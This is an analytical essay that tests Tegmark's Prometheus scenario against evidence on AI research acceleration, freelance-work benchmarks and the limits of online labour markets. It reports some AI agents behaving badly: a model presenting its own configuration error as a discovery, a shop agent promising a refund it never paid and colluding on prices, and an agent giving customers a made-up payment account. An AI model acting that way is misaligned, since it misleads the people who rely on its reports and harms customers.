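The largest figures are hard to believe, since Anthropic's own staff report about 12. If compute matters that much, either progress has sped up by less than 2.8 times, or something besides AI labour has contributed.

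METR's finding is also some evidence against a severe compute bottleneck. If σ were 0.5 and labour and compute mattered equally, no amount of AI labour could make methods improve three times as fast. If σ were zero, AI labour alone could hardly have sped up their improvement. If METR is right that AI caused most of the acceleration, AI must be replacing some experiments or making each one more productive.

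Cotra adds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. If Anthropic's pace stayed doubled without rising further, the next year would bring two years' worth of progress at the old rate. If the pace doubled again over the year, that year would bring about three years' worth, and if it doubled every three months, nearly eleven. The pace would therefore have to keep doubling quickly for superintelligence to arrive within a year, unless superintelligence was only a few years away at the old pace.

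A single doubling isn't enough to tell which of these paths Anthropic is on. Cunningham and colleagues' estimate suggests that the pace would slow without more people and chips, although it relies on models and surveys from before the latest gains. Ord's generation time also limits the pace, because a company that takes months to train a model can complete only a few turns of the loop a year.

### Three years of progress in one

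Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) estimates what would happen once AI could do all AI research. It assumes that 30 AI systems replace each human researcher, and that they are equally capable but think 30 times as fast, so research labour rises 900-fold while compute stays fixed. Davidson and Houlden give a probability of about 60 per cent that better software alone would then produce more than three years' worth of AI progress, measured at the recent pace, within a year, and about 20 per cent that it would produce more than ten years' worth. They think thirty years' worth would require a major change in how AI works.

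The first estimate is of how much faster software would improve as soon as AI took over the research. The median is 8 times faster, with a range from 2 to 32. The evidence includes a survey of just five researchers.

Davidson and Houlden then estimate whether progress would speed up further or slow down, which depends on how many times software doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. Progress accelerates if this number, which they call *r*, is above 1. (It is different from the exponent *r* in the growth equation, though both have their dividing line at 1.) In computer vision, training efficiency doubled about 1.4 times for each doubling of the number of researchers. They raise the figure to about 4 because better software also makes AI more capable and because developers can improve a model after its main training. They then lower it to 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6, to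 account for the lack of new compute, the fixed size of training runs and the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

The adjustments are much larger than the gap between 1.2 and 1, so the estimate is weak evidence about whether the true value is above or below 1. But the forecast of three years of progress in one year depends on that value less than one might expect. Software accounts for half of all progress in the model, so software that improved eight times as fast for a year would provide four years' worth of overall progress even if it never sped up again. With the model's median values, each doubling takes only about 3 per cent less time than the one before. Most of the forecast progress therefore comes from the initial jump in speed, and sustained acceleration matters mainly for the more extreme forecasts.

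The jump depends on σ, which Davidson and Houlden assume is 1. If σ were 0.5 and labour and compute mattered equally, 900 times the labour would less than double the speed of software progress. But they also hold compute constant throughout, and any new chips that arrived during the year would add to the total.

### Gains that need bigger training runs

Even with plenty of experimental compute, AI researchers might have trouble improving a model if its training runs couldn't get larger. In *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho of Epoch AI (2026) explains that some methods save much more compute in large models than in small ones. He discusses a study comparing the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, the older design it replaced. In a training run of 10¹⁵ calculations, the transformer with its modern refinements needed 6.3 times less compute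 than the LSTM for the same result. At 3 × 10¹⁶ calculations, the saving was 26 times, and by extrapolation it would exceed 20,000 times at 10²³.

Most of that gain came from only two innovations, which benefited companies more and more as they trained larger models. Anyone who measured only the results might mistake this for a steady stream of important new ideas. On a fixed cluster like Prometheus's, this source of progress would disappear. But the study's experiments went no higher than 10¹⁸ calculations, so the figure of 20,000 comes from extending a trend across five orders of magnitude.

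In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026), Tom Davidson replies that the problem is real but probably small. He uses invented numbers to show that its size depends on how companies measure their progress. If a company assesses a method after its training runs have grown a thousandfold, it will greatly overstate what the method would have achieved without that growth. But if it compares each year's methods with the previous year's, its training runs may have grown only threefold in between. In his example, the measured gain is then threefold, compared with 2.5-fold at constant compute. He guesses that companies use the yearly comparison and wants them to publish figures that would settle the question.

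Kaplan's account partly supports this reply. He writes that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ calculations, including some that advanced the frontier, and that outside estimates have typically been too high. A reader quoted in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) points out that the very strongest models may still have used more, since Kaplan says only "most". Still, if modest training runs can advance the frontier, larger training runs can't explain all of the recent progress. Ho also notes that AI improved in the year before he wrote without much growth in training compute. He thinks better data is the more likely reason.

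Compute still matters. Kaplan calls it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A company may need to run thousands of experiments to find a method that lets it do its final training run with little compute.

Companies may also have found methods that suit large models because they expected to build them. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI researchers with a fixed amount of compute could get around the limit by looking for methods that suit it, as academics with small budgets already do. Ho thinks such methods are probably hard to find, since people would otherwise have found more of them, but he admits that a large population of brilliant AI researchers might succeed where people haven't.

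### The case for a slower loop

In *Lossy self-improvement* (Lambert, 2026), AI researcher Nathan Lambert accepts that AI is improving itself but expects friction to prevent runaway improvement. He argues that AI agents are good at raising a single score, while the best researchers make many ideas work together and notice when a better score doesn't mean a better model. He also thinks adding more agents soon stops helping. A researcher can get a lot out of three or four agents, and a few people can manage 30 or 40, but hardly anyone can think of 300 useful tasks a day. He expects AIs that manage agents to soon have the same trouble, because similar models tend to suggest similar solutions.

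An experiment by METR, which Cunningham and colleagues describe, supports part of this. Agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. They found cheap improvements at first, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. Human contributors' labour cost about $2,500 for each further 1 per cent of speed, according to interviews with them, and their returns diminished much more slowly than the agents'. A company that ran many more of these agents might therefore mostly find the same easy improvements again.

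In March 2026, Lambert predicted that progress would look more linear than exponential in hindsight. The doubling that METR found at Anthropic doesn't fit a linear trend very well. But Lambert also predicted rapid gains in 2026 as companies applied AI to the easiest parts of their work, and such a temporary burst could also produce the doubling.

The futurist Ramez Naam is more sceptical. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026), he uses Cunningham and colleagues' model and concludes that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. That would put its present strength at 0.1 to 0.2, well below the 0.56 that follows from their figures. One of his arguments, made in September, was that AI progress showed no sign of accelerating. That argument looks much weaker now that METR has published its assessment of Anthropic.

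Naam has better evidence about how AI performs on real research. Benchmarks often measure an AI's "time horizon", the length of the tasks it can complete, measured by how long they would take a person. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), he compares horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with figures OpenAI and Google have published about their internal work. At a success rate of 80 per cent, the extrapolations are 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. An AI with an extrapolated horizon of 33 hours could therefore complete real tasks of only about one hour at OpenAI.

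The strength of the loop depends on how quickly research effort rises as AI improves, so a low level of performance doesn't by itself show that the loop is weak. But Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the extrapolated horizons did. If that continues, each gain in capability may help researchers less than the benchmarks suggest.

Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist, expects people to remain a bottleneck even if AI can do every task anyone can specify, because essential work always remains between the tasks. He points to software companies where AI now writes almost all the code. These companies release software only moderately faster than before, and it isn't clear that their users are better off.

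### Which assumptions matter most

Small changes to Cunningham and colleagues' calculation can reverse its conclusion. They assume algorithmic efficiency triples every year, but Ho's best guess is that it rises tenfold. Using Ho's figure would roughly double the return to research. The table shows the strength of the loop under each assumption. A value above 1 means that acceleration sustains itself.

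| Assumptions | Strength of the loop |
|---|---|
| Efficiency triples each year, and research effort rises as much as staff productivity | 0.56 |
| Efficiency rises tenfold each year | 1.18 |
| Staff account for only half of research effort | 0.28 |
| Both changes together | 0.59 |

Ho's 80 per cent range for yearly efficiency gains is 2 to 50 times. With nothing else changed, the loop's strength would be between 0.36 and 2. It would be lower on a fixed cluster if part of the gain came from larger training runs, and higher if the latest models add more to research per point than earlier ones did.

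The optimists and sceptics mostly agree that ideas get harder to find and that compute matters. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, expect an intelligence explosion, yet they estimate that limiting research on AI capabilities to 15 per cent of companies' compute from January 2027 would delay it by about a year. The two sides disagree mainly about whether AI labour can make up for scarce experiments, and for how long. Companies could test this directly by giving randomly chosen teams more compute, more AI labour or both, and comparing the teams' discoveries. Cunningham and colleagues propose such experiments but note that they would be expensive. As a cheaper substitute, they suggest asking research managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the staff, twice the compute or both.

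### Better at research, but not at everything

Even a self-sustaining loop might not produce an AI that is good at most paid work. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help AI find better algorithms, from broad ones, which produce goods and services that people will pay for. Only the narrow capabilities contribute to the loop, and they are likely to be strongest in work that a program can check.

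Suppose the narrow loop has a total elasticity of 1.2, enough for algorithmic efficiency to keep accelerating. Suppose also that each 1 per cent gain in efficiency weakens its effect on broad capabilities by 0.3 per cent, because those capabilities depend on data that the AI doesn't have. The relevant total for broad capabilities is then 1.2 − 0.3 = 0.9, so their growth would slow down while algorithmic efficiency kept accelerating.

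The narrow loop could also run out of things to improve. Code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast, and an AI that excels at such improvements may then have to wait for progress on a problem it can't solve. But a narrow system might also discover how to learn from far less data, which would quickly make it better at other work.

The Omegas are counting on a similar discovery. If Prometheus's skill at programming AI didn't transfer to other work, they might have excellent algorithms by Friday evening but very little to sell.

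## What an AI can earn from paid online work

To earn money from a job, a seller has to find a client, win the work, do it, get the client to accept it and collect the payment. Prometheus only does the work, and the Omegas handle the other steps.

Small, standard tasks make most of these steps easy. On Mechanical Turk as Tegmark knew it, a customer posted thousands of nearly identical tasks at a fixed price, and any qualified worker could take one without applying. A worker lost very little if the customer rejected a transcript. But *A Data-Driven Analysis of Workers' Earnings on Amazon Mechanical Turk* (Hara et al., 2018) tracked 3.8 million tasks and found that the median worker earned only about $2 an hour.

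A program that transcribes a recording in seconds could do well even at those prices. But the Omegas' customers also couldn't get the same AI anywhere else, an advantage that nobody selling such work has today. In 2026, a company that wants 10,000 images labelled can send them to a model directly.

Freelance projects on sites such as Upwork pay hundreds of dollars, but winning one is harder. Several freelancers send proposals for a job, and the client compares their profiles, ratings and prices before choosing. Many clients then ask for changes before they pay. A confined AI could still do the central part of such a job if its operators brought in the client's files and took out the finished product.

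### The Remote Labor Index

In *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research group, and the data company Scale AI measured how well AI does this central part. They recruited 358 experienced freelancers on Upwork and bought samples of their past work for an average of $41 each. They started with 550 projects and kept 240, mostly real commissions. Each project includes the client's brief, any files needed for the job and the professional's finished work.

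The projects are worth $143,991 in total, an average of about $600 each, though half cost $200 or less. They took the professionals 28.9 hours on average, with a median of 11.5. *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) describes some of the ten public examples. One, which took 60 hours, was to make a 3D model of a set of earbuds and five animations of their features. Another was to arrange "Singin' in the Rain" for a particular set of instruments.

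The AI works alone and gets one attempt. Trained human judges compare its work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects in which the AI's work is at least as good as the professional's. In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, scored 2.5 per cent, or six of the 240 projects.

By July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had succeeded on 15.8 per cent of the test's projects, or about 38 of 240, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 8.3 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 6.3 per cent. Earlier that month, 新智元, a Chinese technology outlet, had reported 16.1 per cent for Fable 5. That figure covered only 218 projects because US export controls had interrupted the test, and counting the other 22 as failures would have given 14.6 per cent.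 With so few projects, luck could move the score by four or five points either way. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models, but nobody seems to have published their scores on this test.

Part of the sixfold rise came from better working conditions. Brand and Burnham report that the first agents had only an hour per project and lacked much of the software they needed. The July agents had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and a powerful graphics chip when they needed one. A second agent reviewed each piece of work as a demanding client would and sent it back for revision. But better conditions can't explain most of the rise, because Claude Opus 4.5 scored only about 4 per cent even after the developers had extended the time limit and installed more software.

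Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* reports that the judges agreed 94.4 per cent of the time. This is weaker evidence of reliable judging than it seems, because almost all of the early work failed. Two judges who each approved a random 3 per cent of projects would agree about 94 per cent of the time (0.97² + 0.03² ≈ 0.94). On its *Remote Labor Index* page, Epoch AI grades the benchmark "Not enough info", meaning it lacks the information to reach a verdict.

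The score depends on which projects the index includes. Judges have to be able to inspect the results in a web viewer, so the index contains a lot of design, video and audio, and leaves out back-end programming, which is one of AI's strengths. By February 2026, the best model had matched or beaten professionals 74 per cent of the time on GDPval, an OpenAI test made up mostly of research and writing tasks, while the best score on the Remote Labor Index was about 4 per cent. An AI that sold reports might therefore do much better than one that sold animations.

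But the index also leaves out jobs that require talking to the client, such as tutoring and customer service. In the jobs it includes, the AI gets a complete brief at the start, so it never has to find out what the client wants. The projects therefore suit a confined system unusually well, except that the agents could browse the web during the test and Prometheus could not.

### How the work fails

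In the first round of tests, 45.6 per cent of the failed projects were of poor quality, with drawings or 3D models that looked like the work of a child or an amateur. Incomplete work, such as videos that stopped early, made up 35.7 per cent. Technical faults such as corrupt or empty files affected 17.6 per cent, and 14.8 per cent were inconsistent, as when a house's design changed from one view to the next. Some projects failed in more than one way. The few successes were mostly sound effects, logos, advertisements, written reports and data retrieval.

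Newer models' failures are less obvious. One client wanted a 3D model of her engagement ring with a different cut of stone, and realistic pictures of it in rose and yellow gold. Fable 5's ring looked much better than earlier attempts, but on closer inspection the prongs holding the stone were crude.

In another project, the client needed a floor plan and pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture made with an image generator, but its 3D model was a misshapen block with no surface detail. A client who looked only at the picture might have paid for it and discovered the problem when the builders asked for measurements.

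When the Center for AI Safety grouped the index's projects by how long they had taken a professional, the models' success rates stayed flat or rose slightly with length. In programming, by contrast, longer tasks are usually harder for models, which is why researchers often describe a model by its time horizon. In the index, the type of work matters more than its length. Current models can finish in minutes some digital art or code that would take a person hours, but they can't reliably transcribe music or test a fast-moving computer game, which a skilled person can do quickly.

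### Why an automated judge was too generous

Paying people to judge every project is slow and expensive, so the Center for AI Safety built an AI judge. It opened both pieces of work in the appropriate software, inspected them and decided whether a client would accept the AI's version. The researchers adjusted its strictness until, like human judges, it approved about 3 per cent of the work of four earlier models. They then tried it on two new models.

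| Model | Approved by people | Approved by the AI judge | Largest possible share of the AI judge's approvals that people would accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% | 35% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% | 44% |

The last column follows from the other two. Even if the AI judge approved everything that people approved, most of its approvals would still be wrong. But it ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it could be useful for tracking progress.

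The Center for AI Safety thinks the judge failed because inspecting the work takes the same skills as doing it. To catch the fake bathroom picture, a judge has to open the 3D file and look at the shape from several sides, and current agents are bad at using 3D software. The newer models' work probably also looks more finished at first glance, which would explain why a standard that worked for older models was too low for these.

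An operator who relied on this judge instead of human reviewers to decide which AI work to deliver would send clients more bad work than good. On Mechanical Turk, the Omegas can manage without reviewers because each job is tiny.

### The margin on a job

If an AI attempts projects like those in the index and gets the human price for each success, its average income per attempt is the success rate multiplied by the average price. For Fable 5, that is 0.158 × $600, or about $95. The researchers let it spend up to $150 on computing per project because it is priced higher than the other models.

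| Agent | Success rate | Average income per attempt | Spending cap per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manus, October 2025 | 2.5% | $15 | $30 |
| GPT-5.5, July 2026 | 6.25% | $37.50 | $50 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, July 2026 | 8.33% | $50 | $50 |
| Claude Fable 5, July 2026 | 15.8% | $95 | $150 |

If Fable 5 used its whole budget every time, it would lose $55 per attempt and get back 63 cents for each dollar spent, while the Omegas get back more than two dollars. The weaker Opus 4.8 would break even. But the researchers set the budget high enough that most projects wouldn't use all of it, so the average cost would be lower. Fable 5 would make a profit if it spent less than $95 per attempt on average.

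The calculation also assumes that the successful projects pay as much as the others. If the AI succeeded mainly on $200 jobs, it would earn only about $32 per attempt on average. The calculation further assumes that clients pay the full human price to a seller who fails five times out of six, that failures cost nothing beyond the computing, and that finding clients is free.

Cheaper computation could turn the loss into a profit quite quickly. Ruby on Rails (2026), which makes open-source software for building websites, compared models on 63 coding runs. Fable 5 solved 57 of them for $146, and its successor, Fable 5.1, solved 58 for $75. If the cost of freelance projects fell by the same proportion, the $150 cap would become about $77, leaving a profit of $18 per attempt. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the next version, released in November, is considerably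 cheaper still. But *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) says that many tasks still aren't worth the price of running Fable 5.2.

An operator can also choose which jobs to take. At Fable 5's success rate, a job has to pay about $950 to cover the full $150 of computing ($150 / 0.158). Since longer projects usually pay more and the AI succeeds on them about as often, the most profitable jobs may be the long, expensive ones. But the AI would fail five out of six of those clients, who had each expected to spend thousands of dollars. The operator could instead take only the kinds of work the AI does well. A $200 job needs a 75 per cent success rate to cover the same $150.

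The next table adds two costs that the index leaves out, using illustrative amounts: a marketplace fee of 10 per cent of each payment, and $40 that the operator spends on unsuccessful proposals for every job won.

| Strategy | Income per attempt | Cost per attempt | Profit or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| All projects, without the added costs | $95 | $150 | −$55 |
| All projects, computing at half price, without the added costs | $95 | $77 | +$18 |
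| All projects, computing at half price | $85 | $117 | −$32 |
| Only $2,000 projects, 15.8% success, full-price computing | $284 | $190 | +$94 |
| Only $200 projects of a suitable kind, 75% success, half-price computing | $135 | $117 | +$18 |

A modest fee and the cost of looking for work cancel the gain from halving the price of computing. The operator can restore the profit by choosing jobs the AI will do well, but nobody has published success rates detailed enough to identify those jobs in advance. The operator could learn the rates by trial and error, though some early clients would get poor work.

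The figures also describe the AI as it was in July. If a newer model doubled the success rate to about 32 per cent at the same cost of $150 per attempt, each attempt at an average project would bring in $190 on average, and the operator would make $40 before any extra costs. The current loss is therefore a poor guide to whether the work will be profitable a year from now.

### Work inside a company

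Epoch AI ran a similar test on its own jobs, giving six models 11 tasks in five areas, including designing graphics, writing short research reports and planning experiments (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each model got a workspace, a Google account and about as much background as a new employee would. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 per cent of the requirements that Epoch would set for an employee. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) count this as failure in *We tried to automate Epoch*, because a manager would have rejected or revised the work on every task. The models may have met the easy requirements and missed the hard ones, so more than 35 per cent of the work may remain for whoever has to fix the result.

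In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a trial experiment on other AI models but set their output limit too low, so 22 per cent of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then reported these failures as an important discovery about what the models could do. Anyone who noticed the mistake could have fixed it easily, but a reader who trusted the report would have been misled. When asked for a graphic in Epoch's style, Fable 5.1 included so much information that the result was hard to read, even though it had plenty of examples to follow. A human designer produced a clean, simple chart.

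Fable 5.1 can usually make an acceptable basic chart on the first try, so the researchers dropped that task from the test as too easy, and Epoch now partly automates it in its daily work. They expect other tasks to follow as AI reaches the required standard. A fairly small improvement in the quality of AI work might therefore sharply raise its value, since a client pays little for a report that is nearly right and full price for one that needs no checking.

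Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that none of the six met the employee standard. But many buyers are less strict than this test. A small shop may be happy with a two-dollar poster that Epoch's designers would reject.

### What clients are paying for

On 10 November 2026, OpenAI and Upwork published a joint study of how AI is changing demand for freelancers. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier* describes larger budgets and more hours for AI-related projects, and new combinations of skills. Both companies benefit from the impression that AI creates work, but the detailed figures support that impression less than the headline does.

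Makhana Mornings' *Bigger AI freelance budgets do not necessarily mean better hourly pay* (2026) reports that fixed-price budgets were about 52 per cent higher for AI-related postings than for other postings for the same type of work in the same month, while the hourly rates offered were only 1.5 per cent higher. Among freelancers hired by the hour, those on AI-related jobs worked about 41 per cent more hours in the first 90 days. Clients who want AI in a project seem to want more work at about the same rate. The figures come from different sets of contracts, so they can't be combined to estimate one worker's earnings, and they don't show that adding AI to a project makes it larger.

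Simple jobs are becoming scarcer. 虎嗅网's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026), a Chinese article on the difficulty of earning extra money, reports that Upwork's managers admitted early in the year that AI was hurting contracts of $500 or less. Entry-level postings fell by 29.3 per cent in the first half of 2026, compared with 19.1 per cent for the market as a whole. More than half of the projects in the Remote Labor Index are priced at $500 or less. By the time an AI can do these projects, clients may already be using AI to do them themselves.

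The number of contracts for generative AI and creative production on Upwork rose by 90 per cent in a year, but average income per contract fell by 13 per cent. Prices will probably fall further when many sellers have similar AI. But some established freelancers have done well. The same article describes a senior marketing consultant who used AI to take on twice as many clients and raised her hourly rate by 20 per cent. Her clients were paying for someone to take responsibility for the result, which is difficult for an anonymous seller to offer.

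Reputation has also become slightly less important. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) summarises a study by Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang at the University of California, Los Angeles, who followed 49,610 Upwork freelancers through about 2.26 million contracts between January 2021 and March 2026. After ChatGPT appeared, a freelancer's education, job history, ratings and profile became about 7.8 per cent less useful for predicting who would get hired in the types of work most exposed to AI. The hourly rate became more useful, and demand fell by about 7 per cent.

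The UCLA Anderson Review explains that AI narrows the gap between what experts and beginners can produce, so one can more easily replace the other. This should help newcomers, including a company that sells work done by AI. But a 7.8 per cent fall leaves most of the value of a good record intact, and newcomers have to compete on price in a shrinking market.

### Agents that have run a business

An AI could earn money by running its own business instead of working for clients. In spring 2025, Anthropic and the start-up Andon Labs ran an experiment called Project Vend, in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small self-service shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The agent chose the products, set the prices, searched the web for suppliers and dealt with customers through the office's messaging system, while people stocked the shelves.

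The shop's value fell from $1,000 to less than $800. The agent was good at finding suppliers of unusual products, but it passed up an easy profit when a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that cost $15 online. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them. Customers also persuaded it to give out discount codes, and for a while it told people to send payments to an account it had made up.

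Newer Claude models did better in a second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025. They ran shops in San Francisco, New York and London, and losing weeks became rare. Much of the improvement came from ordinary business procedures, such as giving the agent proper cost records and making it look up prices and delivery times before it made an offer. But the agent was still gullible. It was ready to agree to buy onions months ahead at a fixed price until someone pointed out that US law bans onion futures trading. When journalists at the *Wall Street Journal* tried a version of the shop in their newsroom, they talked the agent into giving away nearly everything.

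Andon Labs also tests models in a simulation called Vending-Bench, in which an agent starts with $500 and runs a vending machine. In the original version from early 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with about $2,200 in cash and inventory on average, while a person who tried it once finished with $844. But every model sometimes lost track of what it was doing. In one run, Claude wrongly concluded that the business had closed and tried to report the machine's $2 daily fee to the FBI as a crime.

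A harder version simulates a whole year and includes dishonest suppliers. In November 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro finished the simulation with about $5,500, and three months later Claude Opus 4.6 finished with about $8,000. Andon Labs estimated that a good strategy could make around $63,000. Opus 4.6 promised a customer a refund it never sent, and when it competed with other simulated machines, it organised an agreement to keep prices high. Such tactics raise profits in a simulation, but a real business that used them might face customer complaints and prosecution.

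These trials are old for such a fast-moving field, and current models would probably do better. They still show a risk that the Remote Labor Index can't measure. An AI running a shop, unlike one completing a freelance brief, faces customers who have every reason to look for its weaknesses and tell their friends about them. The Omegas avoid this problem because Prometheus never speaks to a customer.

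### Getting paid

An AI can't sign a contract or open a bank account in its own name, so a person or a company has to do so and take responsibility for the work. Freelance marketplaces verify their sellers' identities, partly because they have to know whom they are paying. They may also limit how many accounts one seller can hold and how much of the bidding a program can do.

The Omegas get around such rules with thousands of accounts under false names, which is fraud. This makes the income look easier to earn than it would be for an honest business, which would sell under one name and have every failure count against its reputation. If the marketplace discovered the scheme, it could close the accounts and keep any money it hadn't paid out, and the Omegas might face criminal charges.

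Bad ratings can hurt even a fairly reliable seller. If each job has a 90 per cent chance of satisfying the client, the chance of satisfying all of the first ten clients is only about 35 per cent (0.9¹⁰). At Fable 5's success rate on the index, eight of the first ten would typically be dissatisfied, and the seller might get no more clients. If the operator had people check the work and delivered only the successes, most clients would receive nothing by the deadline, which also leads to bad reviews.

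Earning as much as the AI in the story would also take a huge number of jobs. At $95 an attempt, earning $1 million a day would take about 10,500 attempts a day. One data company analysed 2.2 million Upwork postings from 2025, which is only about 6,000 a day.

Payment also takes time, because clients need to inspect a large project and a marketplace may hold the money in case of a dispute. Suppose an operator makes 100 attempts a day at $77 each and waits three weeks to be paid. The operator has to spend about $162,000 before the first payment arrives. At a profit of $18 per attempt, earning that much takes another three months. If clients paid within eight hours, as they do in Tegmark's story, the operator would need less than $2,600 to get started.

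## Reinvestment, market limits and the purchase of computing power

Quick payment also lets the Omegas reinvest their money three times a day. In Tegmark's story, each dollar spent on server time returns slightly more than two dollars about eight hours later. Money that doubles every eight hours grows eightfold in a day (2 × 2 × 2), or about 9 per cent an hour (2^(1/8) ≈ 1.09). In the version Nautilus printed, Tegmark says a normal investor might be pleased with 9 per cent a year.

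### The first weekend

Tegmark doesn't say how much money the Omegas start with. If it is $1,000, three rounds a day bring in $6,000. To bring in $1 million a day, they must spend 167 times as much per round, which takes about 7.4 doublings, or 59 hours. But Tegmark later describes the million as profit. Since half of the income pays for servers, a $1 million profit takes one more doubling, or 67 hours in all.

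Sales begin on Friday evening, and by Sunday night the Omegas have spent most of a day's $1 million profit on their first film. If they started at eight on Friday and reached full income by eight on Saturday, their money could have doubled only three times. They must then have started with about $42,000, a small sum for a technology company.

Investments whose hourly returns look similar can produce very different totals within days. The team calculates that computer games would return 3 per cent an hour and considers this only "slightly worse" than Mechanical Turk. But over eight days, the games would have multiplied their money 250 times, while doubling every eight hours would have multiplied it almost 17 million times. They consider games anyway because Mechanical Turk can't absorb any more money. If their income had kept doubling every eight hours, it would have grown in six more days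 from $1 million a day to the output of the world economy, somewhat more than $100 trillion a year.

### How much Mechanical Turk could pay

For *Analyzing the Amazon Mechanical Turk Marketplace*, Panos Ipeirotis used a program to record the available tasks every hour from January 2009 to April 2010. On a typical day, workers completed tasks worth $1,155. The program missed tasks that appeared and disappeared between its hourly checks, and it counted a task only once even if several workers did it. Ipeirotis therefore trusted his totals only to within a factor of ten. Even ten times the measured amount, or $11,550 a day, would be little more than 1 per cent of what the Omegas earn.

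The marketplace later grew. The news site Inverse reported a newer estimate by Ipeirotis of $10 million to $150 million a year, or $27,000 to $411,000 a day.

The number of workers gives a rough check. *Demographics and Dynamics of Mechanical Turk Workers* (Difallah, Filatova and Ipeirotis, 2018) estimated that the site had more than 100,000 workers, with about 2,000 active at any moment. It adapted a method ecologists use to estimate an animal population from how many marked animals they catch again. The researchers posted a short survey every 15 minutes for 28 months and tracked how often the same people answered. At the median wage of $2 an hour that Hara and colleagues measured, with 2,000 people working at any moment, workers would earn a total of $96,000 a day. Only 4 per cent of the workers in Hara and colleagues' study made more than $7.25 an hour, and even if everyone had made that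 much, the total would have been $348,000 a day.

The Omegas' programs can do about half of the task categories, so by the newer estimate they could have competed for perhaps $14,000 to $205,000 a day. Tegmark's ceiling is therefore about 5 to 70 times too high for the real marketplace. The tasks in Ipeirotis's data paid 8 cents on average. At that price, earning $1 million a day would take nearly 13 million tasks daily, almost twice as many as his program found in 16 months.

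Working faster would not have created more tasks, because people already completed them about as quickly as customers posted them. The money also came from few customers. One transcription company, CastingWords, posted tasks worth 11 per cent of the total value, so the Omegas could have lost a good part of their income if one customer had cut its pay rates or become suspicious.

News broke in August 2026 that Amazon would close Mechanical Turk on 30 September. TechRadar's *Amazon is shutting down Mechanical Turk after 21 years* connects the decision with AI's growing ability to do such work. In *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here*, Kauffman (2026) writes as someone who had relied on the site for full-time work. The closure means that nobody can earn money there as the Omegas did in their first weekend.

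### Growth with a ceiling

Market saturation is the point at which a market has no more work to offer at the old price. A standard equation for growth towards such a limit is

dR/dt = gR(1 − R/M)

Here *R* is the seller's daily income, *M* is the most the market will pay in a day, and *g* is the growth rate while the seller is still small. When *R* is far below *M*, the bracket is close to 1 and income grows exponentially. As *R* approaches *M*, the bracket shrinks towards zero and growth slows to a stop. The table starts at $6,000 a day, with income doubling every eight hours at first. It compares Tegmark's ceiling with the $96,000 estimated from the worker numbers.

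| Time | No ceiling | Ceiling of $1 million a day | Ceiling of $96,000 a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | $48,000 | $46,000 | $33,000 |
| 2 days | $384,000 | $279,000 | $78,000 |
| 3 days | $3.1 million | $756,000 | $93,000 |
| 4 days | $24.6 million | $961,000 | $96,000 |

After one day, a seller with a ceiling of $1 million earns only 4 per cent less than a seller with no ceiling, so a seller can infer very little about the size of a market from early earnings. Raising the ceiling tenfold allows only 3.3 more doublings, which take 27 hours. To keep growing as fast as they did in their first weekend, the Omegas would have to find a market ten times as large every 27 hours.

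Once their income reaches the ceiling, their savings grow by the same amount every day, so each day adds a smaller percentage. At $1 million a day, they have $10 million after ten days and the next day adds 10 per cent, but after a hundred days another day adds 1 per cent.

Slow payment and falling prices reduce growth even in a market with plenty of work left. The next table shows how long money takes to double if the seller reinvests everything.

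| Return on each dollar spent | Customers pay after 8 hours | After a week | After three weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2.00 | 8 hours | 7 days | 21 days |
| $1.50 | 14 hours | 12 days | 36 days |
| $1.20 | 30 hours | 27 days | 80 days |
| $1.00 | Never | Never | Never |

A 25 per cent price cut moves a seller from the first row to the second, and a 50 per cent cut ends growth. If a freelance business made a profit of $18 on each $77 of computing, as Fable 5 might, and waited three weeks for payment, it would double its money about every ten weeks.

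A large seller can also push the price down by growing. Suppose a unit of work costs $1 to produce and sells for $2, and the price falls by 20 per cent each time the seller doubles its output. Total profit is $1.00 on one unit, $1.20 on two, $1.12 on four and only 19 cents on eight. At sixteen units the seller loses money. Customers keep buying more work as it gets cheaper, but the seller does best by stopping after a single doubling.

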